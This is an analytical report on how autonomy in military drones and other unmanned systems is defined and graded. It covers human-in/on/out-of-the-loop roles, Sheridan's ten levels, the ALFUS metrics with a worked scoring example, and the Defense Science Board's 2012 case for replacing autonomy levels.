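# Classifying autonomy in military unmanned systems: levels, functions and unintended behaviour

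## What autonomy means in an unmanned system, and why armed forces classify it

An unmanned system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard, together with its control station, communication links and operators. Armed forces use these systems to watch, carry supplies, lay and clear mines, and attack. Software now does part of the work that a crew or remote pilot used to do, and this is usually called autonomy. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, using programming that responds to the surroundings.

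Engineers and officers have tried for decades to rate machines' autonomy, most often on a numbered scale. These scales rarely agree, and in 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected autonomy levels altogether. Other schemes classify a machine by the separate tasks it performs or by what happens when it fails.

### One drone, several functions

The vehicle carries an engine, sensors and an onboard computer. The operator works at the control station, which may be a cabin full of screens or a tablet in a trench. The link, usually radio, takes commands to the vehicle and brings video and position reports back. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. People need it to fly the vehicle, navigate, identify targets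 and fire weapons. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of these vehicles crash or drift off course. Others follow a stored program, and engineers call this lost-link behaviour. The vehicle may circle until contact returns, follow a preset route home or land at a chosen spot. A few continue the mission.

A reconnaissance drone that patrols a road and carries a missile has four functions. Flying means holding the aircraft level at a set height and speed. Navigating means working out where it is and following a route. Sensing means pointing the camera and spotting a truck in the picture. Attacking means selecting that truck as a target and releasing the missile. A person or a machine can do each of these, and the choice for one function does not determine the choice for another. An autopilot can hold the height while a person studies the video, or image software can flag every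 truck on the road while a pilot steers by hand.

Boulanin and Verbruggen find the same three capabilities in any function that a machine takes over: sensing, deciding and acting. In navigation, a satellite receiver supplies a position, the software compares it with the next point on the route, and the controls turn the aircraft towards that point. The deciding step can be very crude. Their simplest example is a landmine, whose only rule is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two values.

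Unmanned aircraft vary widely in how they divide the work between people and machines. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) describes two American aircraft, the Global Hawk and the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, that can take off, land and fly from point to point by themselves while a person oversees them and makes the mission-level decisions. The small strike drones used in the war in Ukraine rely much more on people. By CSIS's count, a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera, takes three to six people to hit one target: the pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike. The division can also change during a flight. Many drones in that war carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like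 War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. Boulanin and Verbruggen also took this approach when they coded 381 military systems by function, but they draw on his work, so their agreement is not independent support. Using the term without naming a task causes confusion. CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platform itself, but says a few pages later that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Both statements might be defensible if each specified the functions it referred to.

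### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role while a machine performs a function. With a human in the loop, the machine must wait for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene, or nobody can do so in time. Many writers call the corresponding machines semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous.

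These labels also fit individual functions better than whole machines. On the patrol drone, the autopilot corrects for gusts faster than anyone could check, so the human is out of the loop for that function. The operator is on the loop for navigation, watching the route on a map and able to redraw it. A human is in the loop for firing, because the missile does not launch until a person releases it.

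How much control a human "on the loop" has depends on whether they have time to intervene and are in contact with the weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) has a category for operator-supervised weapons, which must be designed so that people can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that most existing weapons that can find and fire at targets on their own are defensive, and that crews let them fire on their own only when there is too little time for a human to respond. Supervision then relies on people to stop a mistaken attack in the same situations where they are too slow to do the firing themselves.

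Contact with the operator matters just as much. If a jammer cuts the link to the patrol drone, the operator who was on the loop for navigation is now out of it, even though the software is the same. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that can move between semi-autonomy and full autonomy. A label given to the drone before take-off may therefore become wrong during the flight.

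Official usage is not fixed either. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine in which "human in the loop" means that a human initiates actions. The drafters expect a move towards systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. If software picks out the truck and asks for permission to fire, the human is in the loop on the usual definition because a person still approves the shot, but on the doctrine's wording the software initiated the action. A Pentagon official assured Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this assurance is hard to assess without knowing which meaning the official intended.

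### What a classification is for

A buyer has to write down what the machine must do by itself, because the term "highly autonomous" in a contract does not specify this. Scharre proposes asking for enough autonomy to get the job done, and how much that is depends on the environment. By his account, undersea vehicles in 2015 could already run missions without direct supervision, because the sea holds few obstacles. Ground vehicles could follow a leader in a convoy but could not yet navigate without communications among obstacles and people.

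Testers need the same list of functions because each function can fail in its own way. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". After a software change, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features.

Approval rules must distinguish weapons that need senior review from those that don't. Under Directive 3000.09, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected doesn't need this review. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. An unarmed version of the patrol drone could fly, navigate and film for a week with nobody at the controls, and the directive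 still wouldn't apply. It does apply if the drone carries the missile, and how strictly depends largely on whether the operator or the drone selects the targets.

Scharre (2023) comments on these rules in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He led the working group that drafted their first version in 2012, so where he agrees with the directive, his view adds little independent support.

The risk an unmanned system poses depends less on how much autonomy it has than on which tasks it performs autonomously. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that autonomous navigation may raise few legal or ethical problems, while autonomous targeting raises many. Scharre compares a mine with a toaster: both use simple mechanical switches and run without human control once someone has activated them, so a scale that measured only human control would rank them equally despite their different risks.

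The problem is hardest for lawmakers, because a rule about autonomous weapons must specify which weapons it covers. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap. Mother Jones reported that more than 120 countries failed to adopt binding rules at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 and gave themselves two more years. Nearly 100 of them had wanted such rules quickly; the United States, Israel and Russia were among the opponents. Politics was a bigger obstacle than wording, but any eventual text will still need to define autonomous weapons.

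The American definitions are under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS wants the new text to cover software that assigns targets to many drones at once, as well as the drone that delivers the strike. On that view, the autonomous function may be outside the vehicle.

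### Malfunction, interference and attack

Unexpected behaviour in an unmanned system may have a cause inside or outside the machine. A malfunction is a fault in hardware, software or design that arises without outside action, such as a cracked control surface or a coding error. Interference is an accidental or deliberate outside disturbance of links, sensors or navigation. An adversary attack is an enemy act meant to disable, mislead or take over the system. Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. Spoofing feeds the receiver a false signal, which can make a drone calculate a position kilometres from its true one. Hacking gives the enemy access to the software.

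Interference and attack overlap, as when an enemy jams a drone's link. Interference can also come from a friendly radar that swamps the link, and an attack need not disturb any signal if the enemy has hidden malicious code in a supplier's parts. The operator may be unable to tell at the time whether a radio has failed or is being jammed, since both can leave the screen blank.

The Department of Defense uses the word "failure" for all of this. It lists causes including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks and unanticipated battlefield situations. The aim is to prevent what the department calls unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Such a broad term is sensible for that purpose, because the harm to the victim is the same whether a bug or a jammer caused it.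 It is less helpful for determining what the machine was doing at the time and whether anyone had delegated that task to it.

### Planned and unplanned behaviour

Separating four situations helps answer that question. The division was made for this report and has no official standing. It sorts behaviour by what people had planned, whatever the cause.

1. A planned function works. The patrol drone follows its route and films the road.
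2. A planned response to a fault works. The link drops, and the drone flies home as its designers arranged.
3. A planned function works as built but produces a result that nobody wanted. The image software flags military trucks by their shape, and a civilian truck has the same shape.
4. The machine does something that nobody planned. A coding error turns the drone away from its route and sends it over a town.

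The same cause can lead to different situations. Jamming causes an unplanned drift unless the drone has a lost-link program, which flies it home as planned. If the stored route home crosses a hill that is missing from the map, the drone crashes even though the program works as built, which belongs in the third situation.

Behaviour caused by deception is harder to classify. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion in ways the human eye could not detect, and the recognition software labelled it a library even though nothing in the software had broken. Similarly, when a spoofed drone lands on an enemy airfield, its navigation program may have processed the false positions as its programmers intended, although nobody on its own side planned the landing. The working aid counts this as a planned function with an unwanted result, but counts the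 behaviour as unplanned if the attacker has rewritten or crashed the program. Someone who defined the function more broadly, as "bring the aircraft home", could reasonably classify the landing differently.

A single level of autonomy may not be able to describe a whole system. The patrol drone's operator is in the loop for the missile, on the loop for the route and out of the loop for the autopilot. Averaging the three would hide the operator's role in firing the missile, which matters most. Still, it is reasonable to want levels, because a buyer comparing ten machines would like one number and approval rules need a threshold.

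Definitions of autonomy do not settle whether a classification should include unintended behaviour. Boulanin and Verbruggen's summary defines autonomy as the ability to perform an "intended task", which excludes such behaviour, but the definition in their main text omits the word "intended". There is a decent case for excluding it, since nobody would say that a car becomes more autonomous when its brakes fail. But a drone that has lost its link and flies off with a missile on board is operating without a human, and whoever approves it for service has to account for that possibility somewhere.

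## Scales of autonomy, from Sheridan's ten levels to the NIST framework

The idea of levels of automation comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate unmanned undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching depths where the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot to do it alone. The practical course was to add some computing to a remotely controlled arm and leave the planning to a person.

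In the late 1970s, an operator could teach an experimental robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If it met resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. While its program runs, such an arm is neither manually controlled nor independent, and the ten levels gave engineers terms for this kind of intermediate arrangement.

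Most people now know the scale in the form used by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
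6. The computer allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the human hears about it.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

These levels describe who settles a single decision. Suppose the software on the patrol drone has found a truck. At level 4 it recommends an attack and the operator has to launch the missile. At level 5 the operator only has to approve, and at level 6 the drone launches unless the operator objects in time. The step from 5 to 6 changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond, so if a jammer cuts the link, a drone at level 5 holds its fire while one at level 6 shoots. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator is told afterwards. The levels are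 ranked, but the steps between them are uneven, so averaging the numbers is risky.

Sheridan's scale makes finer distinctions than the terms in, on and out of the loop. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, used it to argue that air traffic controllers had more choices than simply being in or out of the loop. Decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were then appearing at their workstations. All of these leave the human in the loop, but choosing from a full list of options is a different job from approving the one option a computer has picked.

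In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each its own level, rather than grading the whole machine. Under their model, a drone can be highly automated in finding trucks and barely automated in attacking them. Scharre made a similar argument fifteen years later about naming the task when describing a machine as autonomous.

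### The Air Force levels and the Pentagon's roadmaps

The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted to rate how capable an unmanned aircraft was, rather than who approved its decisions. Bruce Clough, an engineer there, presented the laboratory's autonomous control levels in a 2002 conference paper, *Metrics, Schmetrics! How The Heck Do You Determine A UAV's Autonomy Anyway?* The scale ran from 0, a remotely piloted vehicle, to 10, full autonomy. The levels in between covered aircraft that fly a preplanned mission, cope with faults, coordinate with one another and build a picture of the battlespace.

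The Pentagon's roadmaps for unmanned aircraft, its long-range development plans, printed a shorter ladder in the same spirit:

1. Remotely guided
2. Real-time health and diagnosis
3. Adapts to failures and flight conditions
4. Replans its route on board
5. Group coordination
6. Group tactical replanning
7. Group tactical goals
8. Distributed control
9. Group strategic goals
10. Fully autonomous swarms

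The 2005 roadmap plotted these ten levels against time, with aircraft in service near the bottom and planned combat aircraft above them. Officials could see what level a programme had reached and what level its funding was meant to achieve. For that purpose, a chart with ten short labels was probably better than a long report.

The ladder is an odd measure because levels 2 to 4 concern an aircraft's ability to look after itself, while levels 5 and above require more than one aircraft. Two drones that shared their positions but needed constant supervision might therefore qualify for level 5, above a lone drone that flew for a month without a command, which could reach only level 4. Level 3 also counts responding to failure as autonomy, so a drone arguably earns credit for flying home when its link drops. That makes sense if its designers planned the response, but the label doesn't include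 that condition.

### What ALFUS set out to measure

By 2003 there were too many autonomy scales. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008) lists five bodies that had described their own levels, including the Air Force laboratory, the Army Science Board and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. NASA was working on another set for a crewed spacecraft. In July 2003 NIST held a first workshop, where people from more than 20 government organisations explained what they wanted to measure. They formed a working group and tied its early work to the Army's Future Combat Systems, which was then the Pentagon's largest planned family of robots.

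After seventeen workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) published the group's models in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, as a first version with many gaps. They define autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve its assigned goals. Their definition of unmanned systems includes unattended munitions but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. They also distinguish levels of autonomy from four modes of operation: remote control, teleoperation, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous.

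The group's definition of "level of autonomy" changed between 2004 and 2007. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2004), an earlier edition of the group's terminology, based the level on the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and how much the human had to do. A "summary model" then reduced these to a linear scale ending at 10. By 2007 the group used "level of autonomy" for human independence alone, and called the three factors together "contextual autonomous capability". A system rated 7 under the 2004 terminology could therefore get a different number in 2008 even if its software had not changed.

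Huang and colleagues justify the three axes with the example of a washing machine. It needs no human during a wash cycle, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because washing clothes is an easy task in an easy environment. Workshop participants raised a similar question about ants, which need no operator. An ant might score as high on human independence as the Army's best robot, and only the other two axes would distinguish them.

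### The metrics on each axis

Mission complexity has four groups of metrics. The first covers the structure of the work: how many layers of subtasks the mission has, how many vehicles take part, how many decisions they face and how precise their actions must be. The second covers collaboration, from none to cooperation at the level of the whole mission. The third covers planning, including how much of the mission the machine can carry out without a prepared plan. The fourth covers situation awareness, from perceiving what is happening now to projecting what will happen next.

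The central idea on the environmental axis is a ratio:

environmental complexity = possible choices ÷ choices that achieve the task

On a flat, empty field every move works, so the ratio is 1. If a vehicle has ten possible moves and only two get it through, the ratio is 5. If no move works, complexity is infinite. The ratio does not measure how hard a correct move is to carry out. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble both have a ratio of 1, but the tunnel is harder to get through. Huang and colleagues therefore add a scale of difficulty, on which a bridge only 5 per cent wider than the vehicle counts as highly restrictive.

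Two further metrics rate how fast the surroundings change and how well the machine can tell objects apart. A draft checklist adds terrain, weather, jamming, enemy fire and decoys. The group had no formulas for these factors and explained why they are hard to write. Clay, for example, may be easy to cross until heavy rain makes it nearly impassable for a light vehicle. The score also depends on the vehicle's size, since a large vehicle can cross ditches that stop a small one but gets stuck at narrow bridges.

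Human independence is easier to measure, at least in part. Two metrics are the share of mission time in which people intervene and the share of the plan that people made beforehand. A third is the level at which the human gives orders, from assigning a mission down to moving a single servo. The others are the machine's initiative in communicating and the operator's workload, which the group proposed to rate as low, medium or high but had not defined those ratings. Sheridan's levels are also a candidate metric, called "robotic independence", which the group had not adopted by 2007.

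The framework's reference table grades autonomy from 0 to 10 by intervention time. Level 0 is pure remote control. Intervention for 66 to 95 per cent of the mission puts a machine at levels 1 to 3, 36 to 65 per cent at levels 4 to 6, and 6 to 35 per cent at levels 7 to 9. At level 10, intervention is close to zero.

### From metrics to a summary score

To score a mission, evaluators first break it into tasks and subtasks. They rate the lowest subtasks on each metric, multiply each rating by a weight and take an average. Those averages feed into the score of the task above, again with weights, until the mission has its own score. Huang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle moving to a standoff position during a reconnaissance. It gets 6 on one mission-complexity metric with a weight of 1, and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2:

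(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

The group divides by the number of metrics rather than by the total weight, so two perfect tens would come out at 11. Dividing by the total weight of 2.2 would lower the 7.8 to about 7.1. The group left open whether weights should add up to a fixed total and told users to keep to weights of zero and one in the meantime, though its own example uses other weights. It also saw that averages can mislead. Clever tactics can't make up for a vehicle's poor perception, so in such a case the lower score should stand.

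Two missions by the patrol drone show how the scoring works. On the first, it watches a mapped road in open country. The operator names the road, the drone works out the route and reports any truck it sees, and the operator takes over for about a tenth of the flight. On the second, it looks for one truck in a town while an enemy jams satellite navigation. A pilot steers it between buildings by hand for about four fifths of the flight, with advice from soldiers on the ground. The scores below are invented and use equally weighted scales from 0 to 10. They leave out operator workload, which has no agreed scale.

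| Axis | Metric | Road patrol | Town search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Tasks and decisions | 3 | 6 |
| | Collaboration | 1 | 3 |
| | Planning and analysis | 4 | 6 |
| | Situation awareness | 4 | 5 |
| | Average | 3 | 5 |
| Environmental complexity | Scarcity of workable moves | 1 | 6 |
| | Rate of change | 2 | 5 |
| | Difficulty of telling objects apart | 3 | 4 |
| | Average | 2 | 5 |
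| Human independence | Time without intervention | 9 | 2 |
| | Planning done by the drone | 8 | 3 |
| | Level at which the human gives orders | 5 | 1 |
| | Initiative in communicating | 6 | 2 |
| | Average | 7 | 2 |
| All three axes | Average | 4 | 4 |

If "level" means human independence, the same aircraft with the same software has an autonomy level of 7 on the road and 2 in the town. The average over all three axes is 4 for both missions, so a commander who saw only that number would not know that the town mission needs a pilot for most of the flight and the road mission hardly needs one.

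The patrol and the search also tie under another method in the framework's appendix, which replaces each axis score with a coarse one (1 for levels 1 to 3, 2 for levels 4 to 6, 3 for levels 7 to 9) and adds them up. The patrol gets 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and the search 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Weighting the axes does break the tie. A buyer who is short of pilots might count human independence double, which gives the patrol 4.75 and the search 3.5, but the ranking then reflects the buyer's priorities as much as the drone.

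The second column has a deeper problem. The town search gets its points for a complex mission in a complex place, but the pilot dealt with most of that complexity. Workshop participants disagreed about whether mission complexity should depend on who does the work. Some thought that a mission makes the same demands whoever performs it, and others that people and machines break the work up differently. The scores above follow the first view, so adding the axes together credits the drone with the pilot's skill.

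Huang and colleagues ask whether a designer should treat scores of 5, 5 and 5 as equivalent to 2, 5 and 8, or to 7, 2 and 6, since each set adds up to 15. They leave the answer to later research. The group generally thought that a single index was too simple to convey what a machine can do.

### Why programme managers wanted levels

The experts distrusted a single number, but the military users in the workshops kept asking for one because they had struggled for years to state their requirements in a common way. They wanted shared definitions, so that organisations could compare systems without first arguing about words, and a way to say how much autonomy they expected from a machine. Decision makers needed a version they could grasp quickly, while engineers and testers needed one detailed enough to check.

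Autonomy levels work reasonably well for setting requirements and tracking progress. A contract can set one level as the minimum and a higher one as the goal, and a programme can make the next level its milestone for the following year. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* compares them to technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate how close an invention is to being usable, and adds that regulators may want different rules for different levels. Huang reported in 2008 that three published standards, covering rescue robots, unmanned aircraft and undersea vehicles, had adopted or referred to the group's terminology to a significant extent.

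Huang and colleagues also postulate, without reporting a test of it, that the risk of a mission grows with the gap between the capability it requires and the capability the machine has. If heavy jamming over the town means that the drone must operate at a human independence of 6, and it can only manage 2, planners should identify the shortfall before take-off. This is a sensible use of the numbers, but it works only if the three axes stay separate.

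The case for ALFUS is weakest on comparison between projects. The group concluded that comparing capability across programmes might or might not be feasible, because each programme could choose its own metrics, weights and levels. Young (2007), a NASA paper from the same year, described a continuing debate over how to define and measure the performance of autonomous aircraft. The group had first tailored its work to Future Combat Systems, a programme the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. That programme used a simple scale of five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. Its contractors presented these levels as consistent with ALFUS, and they were, but a manager who wanted only a one-word label for each robot could have had one without the group's workshops.

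### How far ALFUS meets the complaint

In 2012 the Defense Science Board objected to fixed levels because people and machines share the functions of one system in different ways, and the shares change during a mission. ALFUS already allowed for much of this by 2007. Its users can score single tasks or subsystems as well as whole vehicles, so the patrol drone's flying and firing can have separate scores. Users can still see the three axes beside any total.

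Newman (2021), in *Coming to Terms*, makes a more basic objection to scales of autonomy, naming ALFUS among them. Newman argues that a person or system performs a task either autonomously or under supervision, with nothing in between to put on a scale. That is a fair point about one task at one moment, but a mission contains many tasks, and the share that a machine performs unsupervised can be measured. Supervision also comes in degrees, depending on how much time the operator has to intervene.

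Ranking autonomy by level also suggests that higher is better. Huang and colleagues describe the highest level as the ultimate goal for autonomy. *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, argues that a high level isn't necessarily desirable for many tasks, and that the best designs combine human and machine control. The ALFUS metrics don't rule out such designs, but a scale with "fully autonomous" at the top makes a level 5 design look unfinished.

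ALFUS does not adequately account for change over time. Huang and colleagues accept that all three scores vary during a mission, but they normally use one nominal value for the whole mission and list the relation between nominal and momentary values as unresolved. An average over a two-hour flight is a poor measure of the scores during the thirty seconds in which the drone selects a target.

The framework barely accounts for unintended behaviour. Its definition of autonomy covers only the pursuit of assigned goals, so a drone that drifts off after losing its link is not acting autonomously. But the metrics don't test whether the drone is pursuing those goals. Once a jammer has cut the link, nobody can intervene, so the share of human intervention falls to zero and the drone moves towards level 10 on that metric. The evaluator can also record the jamming, but it counts as a more complex environment,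 which raises the combined score further.

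## The Defense Science Board's case for replacing levels

In July 2012, a Defense Science Board task force advised the Pentagon to abandon its efforts to define levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), explains why and proposes a replacement. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of Draper Laboratory chaired the task force, whose members included academics, retired senior officers and employees of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems.

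The Pentagon had asked the task force to look for more aggressive uses of autonomy. The task force found that the services were neglecting functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, navigation between waypoints and return to base after a loss of communications. It saw the preoccupation with levels as one of the obstacles to wider use.

The Defense Science Board defined autonomy as a capability, or set of capabilities, that makes a particular action automatic or, within programmed limits, "self-governing". Any capability people delegate to the machine counts as autonomous. By this definition, the patrol drone's autonomy is a list of delegated tasks, so there is no overall amount to measure.

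### Attention to the computer

The Defense Science Board complained that levels direct attention to the computer, even though the mission depends on how the computer and its operator work together. Programme managers who want a higher level will spend their money on the machine. Suppose the patrol drone's makers add software that spots trucks. The drone may move up a level, but the operator needs a screen that explains why the software flagged a particular truck, and no level requires one. The Board thought that neglecting such displays left operators with no reason to trust the system.

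The complaint fits the Pentagon's 2005 ladder well. Above the lowest level, "remotely guided", none of its ten labels refers to a person. The complaint fits Sheridan's scale and ALFUS less well, since both account for the human's share of the work, but it still has some force because neither captures whether the person can do that share properly. Sheridan's level 5, for example, includes both an operator who approves each shot using a clear picture and one who approves it using a blurred picture.

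The Board also warned against what it called the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's job without changing anyone else's work. In 2012, soldiers often used two people for one small drone, one to fly it and one to watch the raw video. The Board believed that existing software would let a single part-time operator run several drones. A soldier would name a type of object and an area to search, and the software would plan the flight and send an alert when it found something. This would remove the need for a pilot, but the remaining operator would have to decide which alerts to believe.

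### Several levels at once

Levels also imply that machines come in distinct grades of intelligence, and that designers can build a class of vehicle to operate at one grade for a whole mission. The Defense Science Board instead described autonomy as a continuum, from humans controlling every decision to humans delegating many functions and supervising loosely.

The objection to distinct steps is not very convincing on its own. People often divide a continuum into numbered grades for convenience, as sailors do with wind, and some of Sheridan's steps mark real breaks, such as whether software waits for approval before it fires. The Board's point about intelligence is stronger. A machine can act alone without being intelligent, as the landmine shows, so an official who reads a high level as a sign of intelligence has misunderstood what most of these scales measure.

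The Board's better argument is that a mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous and some sequential, and each can have its own division of work between human and computer. A system can therefore be at several levels at once. The patrol drone is an example, because the human has different roles for its autopilot, route and missile. The same argument undermines the Board's own continuum, because it is also a single ordered scale.

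The Board's argument does not rule out a separate level for each function. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had proposed this in 2000, and ALFUS lets users score individual subtasks. But these levels can still change during a mission. Losing the link in mid-flight, for example, changes the level for navigation, so each score needs a time attached.

### From vocabulary to roadmap

According to the Defense Science Board, most of the Pentagon's level schemes came from popular versions of Sheridan's early work. The Board describes this as work for NASA, although the ten levels appeared in the 1978 undersea study. Sheridan wanted to give engineers words for the state of a human and a machine at a given time in a mission. Later readers took the levels to mean that autonomy means handing over a complete task, that a vehicle has a single level, and that each level is harder to achieve than the one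 below. Planners then turned the levels into development milestones.

This is a fair account of how people misused Sheridan's scale. Nothing in the scale makes level 7 harder to build than level 5. Software that fires and then reports (level 7) may well need less programming than software that asks permission, waits and copes with a refusal (level 5). But the criticism doesn't apply to every roadmap. The Air Force laboratory designed its own scale to rate capability, and an aircraft that adapts to damage is harder to build than one that a pilot steers by radio.

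The Board's most serious charge is that these roadmaps produced brittle designs, which perform well in the conditions their designers expected and break down outside them. The Board argues that when a roadmap makes particular computer functions into milestones, a programme delivers those functions and neglects the less visible ones that keep a system useful when conditions change. People then have to fill the gap when something unforeseen happens, so the service needs more staff. It also can't easily move the system to a new kind of mission.

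That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Board does not compare programmes that followed levels with programmes that didn't, and its own history of the period provides another explanation. Because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the military put prototypes into service before testing was finished. Troops then used them in ways nobody had planned. Designers had thought of these aircraft as remotely operated platforms and had given little thought to autonomy of any kind.

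Many of the Board's figures concern the Predator, an armed surveillance aircraft that crews fly by satellite link. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a study for the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, dates the Predator's surveillance flights over the Balkans to the late 1990s. The Air Force laboratory presented its levels in 2002, so they can't have shaped the original aircraft. They may have misdirected later upgrades, but the Predator's staffing problems aren't evidence that they did.

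### Who decides what, and when

The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with a reference framework. Designers would look at the same system in three ways and state explicitly which mental tasks belong to people and which to the computer. The Board presented the framework as a candidate for the Pentagon to refine, and it wanted a refined version to apply to every autonomous system programme.

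The cognitive echelon view sorts tasks by the rank of the person who would otherwise do them. The vehicle or sensor operator moves the vehicle, points the sensors, manages communications and monitors the machine's health. The section or team leader plans the mission, changes the plan and coordinates several vehicles. The mission commander assesses the wider situation, chooses between plans and prepares for contingencies. At each rank, a person, a computer or both together can do each task.

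This view captures things that a vehicle's level does not. The Board found that most autonomy in 2012 was at the lowest rank, where software turned waypoints into steering commands. Staffs still did much of the work of assigning dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets by hand, though the Board considered it well suited to software. If headquarters installed a program that chose which road the patrol drone should watch, the drone's level would stay the same even though software had taken over an important decision. CSIS's 2026 request for rules on software that assigns targets to many drones addresses the same gap in vehicle levels.

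The mission timeline view shows how people and computers divide the work across three phases. Before and during launch, software can plan the route, prepare contingency plans and fly the take-off. People can also set limits then on what the machine may later decide. During the main phase, software can follow waypoints, watch for failures and replan when the situation changes. At the end, it can sort the data, fly the vehicle home and land it. The Board expected people and computers to exchange roles repeatedly as events unfolded.

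Before the patrol drone takes off, software proposes a route and the section leader approves it. On patrol, the drone follows the route while the operator watches and can redraw it. If the link drops, the drone flies home on a stored route, and the person who matters most for navigation is now the leader who approved that route an hour earlier. An average level for navigation would not show the leader's part in the flight home.

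The drawback of this detail is that the framework produces no score, so buyers and approval officials don't get the single number or the threshold that made levels attractive.

### Five trade-offs

The remaining view concerns the performance of the whole human-machine system. The Defense Science Board compared autonomy to the air in a balloon. Autonomy expands what the system can do, but the balloon may burst if designers ignore any of five trade-offs.

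| Trade-off | What designers must balance | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones | Greater brittleness |
| Plans | Efficient pursuit of a plan against thorough checks that it still applies | Commitment to the wrong plan |
| Impact | Centralised action against action spread over several units | High cost of coordination |
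| Perspectives | A detailed local view against a wide one | Data overload and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals against long-term goals | Breakdown of cooperation |

The Board's short list of definitions swaps the meanings of "impact" and "perspectives". The table here follows its longer explanation.

The Board's example for fitness is the growth in demand for surveillance drones. Planners had expected 20 orbits, each a continuous patrol over one area, but commanders came to want 85, more than the system's designers had provided for. The Air Force was then flying about 57 and aiming for 65. The Board reported that a single patrol might require 170 people. At that rate, 85 patrols would take 14,450 people, against 3,400 for the original 20.

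The rise from 20 to 85 does not explain why each patrol needed so many people. This was partly because a patrol lasts 24 hours and needs several shifts, and about a third of the staff who supported Air Force drones were processing sensor data. The problem outlasted the Board's report, and ten years later Penney and colleagues put the figure at roughly 200 people per patrol.

The patrol drone illustrates the trade-off in plans. Its route software is designed on the assumption that the trucks will stay on the road, which saves computing power. If they turn off across a field, the drone keeps filming an empty road, even though every part of it is working as designed. More thorough software would keep checking whether the trucks were still on the road, but it would need more computing power and might raise more false alarms.

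Under the heading of impact, the Board considered how much to decide aboard each vehicle and how much to decide centrally. A stealthy drone, for example, needs more autonomy on board. Staff with too much central control micromanage their vehicles, while those with too little lose track of what a scattered group is doing and miss the side effects of their own orders. People may also distrust the machines so much that they hardly use them.

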